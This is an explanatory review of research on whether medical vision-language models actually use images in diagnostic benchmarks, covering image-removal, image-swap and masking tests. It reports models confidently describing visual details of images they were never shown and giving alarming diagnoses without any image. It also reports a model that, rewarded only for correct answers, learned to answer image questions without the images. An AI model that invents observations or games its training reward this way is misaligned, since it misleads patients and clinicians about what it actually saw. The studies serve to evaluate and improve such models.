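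### Checking the model's explanations

Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4V to describe each quiz image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason towards an answer. Physicians compared each part with the journal's official explanation. In 35.5% of the cases that GPT-4V answered correctly, they found a flaw in at least one part. The image descriptions were flawed most often, in 27.2% of these cases, compared with 12.4% for reasoning and 8.9% for recalled knowledge.

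Some of these flaws may have been small, because the grading scale included "partially correct" for descriptions that missed only minor details. But the physicians may have overlooked other flaws. Each specialty had one reviewer, and reviewers who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws.

Physicians can identify a wrong description this way, but they can't tell whether a correct one, such as that of the coral-red glow in the erythrasma case, came from the picture.

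In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this problem directly by asking models 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

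Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of medical image, 200 times each, without giving it the images. It reported diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model might return an alarming diagnosis instead of asking for the picture.

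### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave newer models the NEJM quiz cases with and without the images, much as the Harvard team had done with GPT-4V Turbo. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Image and text | Text only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 |
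| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 29.6 |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher without the images than GPT-4V Turbo had with them (63%), although the two sets of cases weren't identical. On a similar set of illustrated cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by only 3.7 points. So how much a model appears to depend on images varies with the benchmark as well as the model.

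Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM cases that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer.

GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images, even though the text of these cases contained no useful clues. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the public questions or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct. The answer options also seem to have mattered, because GPT-5's score without the images fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated cases. GPT-5 may have recognised the original set of options, or found a clue in how they related to one another.

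The same change had the opposite effect when GPT-5 could see the image, raising its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues are surely right that the task became easier, because a rash is easy to tell apart from an eye disease. But GPT-5 could now do no better than guess from the text alone, so the rise from 20% to 90.9% must have come from the image. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can recognise at least the broad content of medical images.

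Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six other benchmarks, three of them medical. Four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy on average. This figure exaggerates the role of the text because it includes lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scored 70% with the images could guess at random without them and still keep about 71% of its accuracy.

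For their most striking result, they trained a small text-only model on the public practice questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, this model outscored all the frontier models tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The benchmark's wording therefore contains enough clues for a high score without any ability to read an X-ray. The result shows little about how the frontier models reach their answers, because the small model had studied hundreds of thousands of similar questions and the frontier models had received no such training from the team.

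Scores without images also depend on how researchers run the test. When Asadi and colleagues left out the image without telling GPT-5.1, it did better on most types of question than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found a similar problem when they replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Given these replacements, three models that had used the real X-rays either declined to answer or said "no" whenever they were asked if a disease or abnormality was present. Their accuracy then depended just on how often "no" was the right answer.

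### Replacing the image with another patient's

Swapping in another medical image avoids this problem, because the model still has a realistic picture to interpret. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 NEJM cases, choosing new images that made an originally wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the fall as a sign that the models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

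The result is also evidence that the models used the images. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have kept giving its original answers, which were now wrong, and its accuracy after the swap could not have been much above 17%. Instead, it chose the new correct answer about half the time.

Lotfinia and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test on eight open systems, using 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a particular abnormality was present, they replaced the X-ray with one that had the same correct answer and, separately, with one that had the opposite answer. A system that reads the X-ray should change its answer only in the second case.

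Google's Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the original, and 54% when it had the opposite one. The difference, about 31 points, measures image use. LLaVA-Med-7B, from the same family as the weakest model in the Harvard comparison, scored zero because it answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored only 1.4 because it changed its answers about equally often after both kinds of swap.

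Gemma therefore kept nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. It may have ignored the image in those cases, or it may have read the X-rays poorly. Lotfinia and colleagues show that their measure equals the share of abnormalities a model detects, plus the share of clear X-rays it correctly identifies as clear, minus one. A difference of 31 points corresponds to an average accuracy of about 65% on the two kinds of X-ray. A model that examined every X-ray and misread about a third of them would produce the same result.

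The calculation also suggests that asking the same question about X-rays with and without the abnormality is a simple way to improve a benchmark. One text-only model in the study scored 91.8% on questions where the abnormality was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". On questions with both kinds of X-ray, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) was no better than chance.

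Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the part of the X-ray where a radiologist had marked the abnormality. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers from the three text-and-image models that responded to the swaps. Covering an equal area in a far corner changed only 3% to 10%. The marked region mattered, but most of the correct answers stayed the same without it.

Two radiologists who saw the covered X-rays also kept most of their correct answers. One changed 38% of them and the other 13%, while the three models changed between 21% and 28% on the same cases. Useful evidence often remained outside the covered area, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a reader ignored the picture. The radiologists were more accurate than the eight systems on the original X-rays, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

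Training on medical images doesn't necessarily make a model rely on them. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 questions. Developers had trained one version on medical image questions and rewarded it only for correct answers. It scored 58.8% with the images, barely above the original model's 56.5%. Without the images, it scored 54.8%, compared with 34.5% for the original. It had apparently learned to answer image questions without the images.

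Zafar and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward for changing the answer when they swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy with the real images rose to 63.3%. But when they cut the images into small patches and shuffled them, the new model gave the same answer as with the intact images 70% of the time, up from 52% for the original model. By this measure, it had become less sensitive to the image. Some of the accuracy gain may also come from familiarity with the questions, since the training and test questions came from overlapping benchmarks.

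### Signs of improvement

The Harvard lab's later work gives some evidence on newer models. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks built from 7,102 of the NEJM's hospital cases and the complete Image Challenge. The lab used it to test Dr. CaBot, which in these tests combined OpenAI's o3 with a tool for searching the medical literature.

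CaBot scored 81% on the text tasks and 68% on the multimodal ones, which involve images. The 13-point gap is hard to interpret because the tasks differ in much more than whether they include images. The text tasks include diagnosing a long case, answering multiple-choice questions about it and finding the paper that supports a medical claim. The multimodal tasks include the Image Challenge, multiple-choice questions about published figures, and diagnosing a case from its images and tables alone. The tasks have different scoring rules and different odds of guessing correctly, and those with more questions count for more in the average. Most Image Challenge cases also come with informative text.

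CaBot's search tool probably widened the gap. CaBot beat o3 alone by 5 points on the text tasks but by only 1 point on the multimodal tasks.

CPC-Bench separates out the 230 quiz cases that contain only an image and the question "What is the diagnosis?" Buckley and colleagues used these cases and the questions about published figures to compare performance by specialty. CaBot did best in dermatology (79%) and on microscope images of tissue (76%), and worse in radiology (58% to 67%) and cardiology (58%).

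These scores suggest considerable progress since GPT-4V Turbo, which did worse than the anonymous respondents on the quiz's shortest questions. But not all the questions are the same, and several CPC-Bench tasks have no large set of human results for comparison. Buckley and colleagues still conclude that language models struggle to interpret images and combine them with text.

Gu and colleagues' results also suggest improvement. Adding the image raised GPT-5's score on the NEJM cases by 13 points, slightly less than the 15 points for GPT-4V Turbo. But GPT-5 already scored 67.6% from the text alone, so it had fewer mistakes left to correct. Adding the image closed 41% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-5, compared with 29% for GPT-4V Turbo. Gu and colleagues report that newer models did better even under their stricter tests, though they describe the gains as modest.

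Asadi and colleagues looked for improvement on questions that models couldn't answer from the text alone. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On one medical benchmark, this left 514 of 2,000 questions. Many of the removed questions may have been good tests of vision, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

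With the images restored, Gemini 3 Pro answered 52.3% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 39.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models had failed these questions without the images, so Gemini 3 Pro was evidently getting useful information from them. On a benchmark of microscope images, however, all three models scored between 15% and 23% after the same procedure, and guessing would score 20%. The procedure tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low scores may partly reflect misleading text. Asadi and colleagues say their results don't show that models never use images.

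In April 2026, Manrai told Harvard Magazine that his team was also studying how models handle images and other medical signals, and the magazine reported that the results were improving rapidly. He was discussing a different, text-only study in which an AI model had outperformed doctors. He cautioned that doctors also have to interpret scans and listen to patients, and called for prospective clinical trials, which follow patients as their care takes place. The image-removal and image-swap tests described here don't include the models released in the autumn of 2026, so they may underestimate the best current systems.

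### How others received the study

The quiz study seems to have attracted little press coverage. News stories about the lab have focused on Dr. CaBot and on the lab's comparisons of AI with doctors in text-based diagnosis.

Researchers have since discussed both the model's win over humans and its reliance on text. Jin and colleagues, writing in July 2024, began with recent studies in which GPT-4V had outperformed doctors on medical challenges. This was close to the main result of the study's 2023 version, the only one then available, though that version's human respondents were anonymous. By 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues had cited the finding that accuracy on clinical image challenges rises with the amount of informative text, which matches the main conclusion of the 2024 version.

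The later tests were not necessarily responses to the Harvard study. Jin and colleagues began collecting GPT-4V's answers in October 2023, the month before the study's first preprint appeared. The concern that models rely on the text instead of the image is much older than GPT-4V. Zafar and colleagues trace it to a 2016 study in which models that answered questions about everyday pictures could keep nearly all of their accuracy when researchers replaced the pictures with noise.
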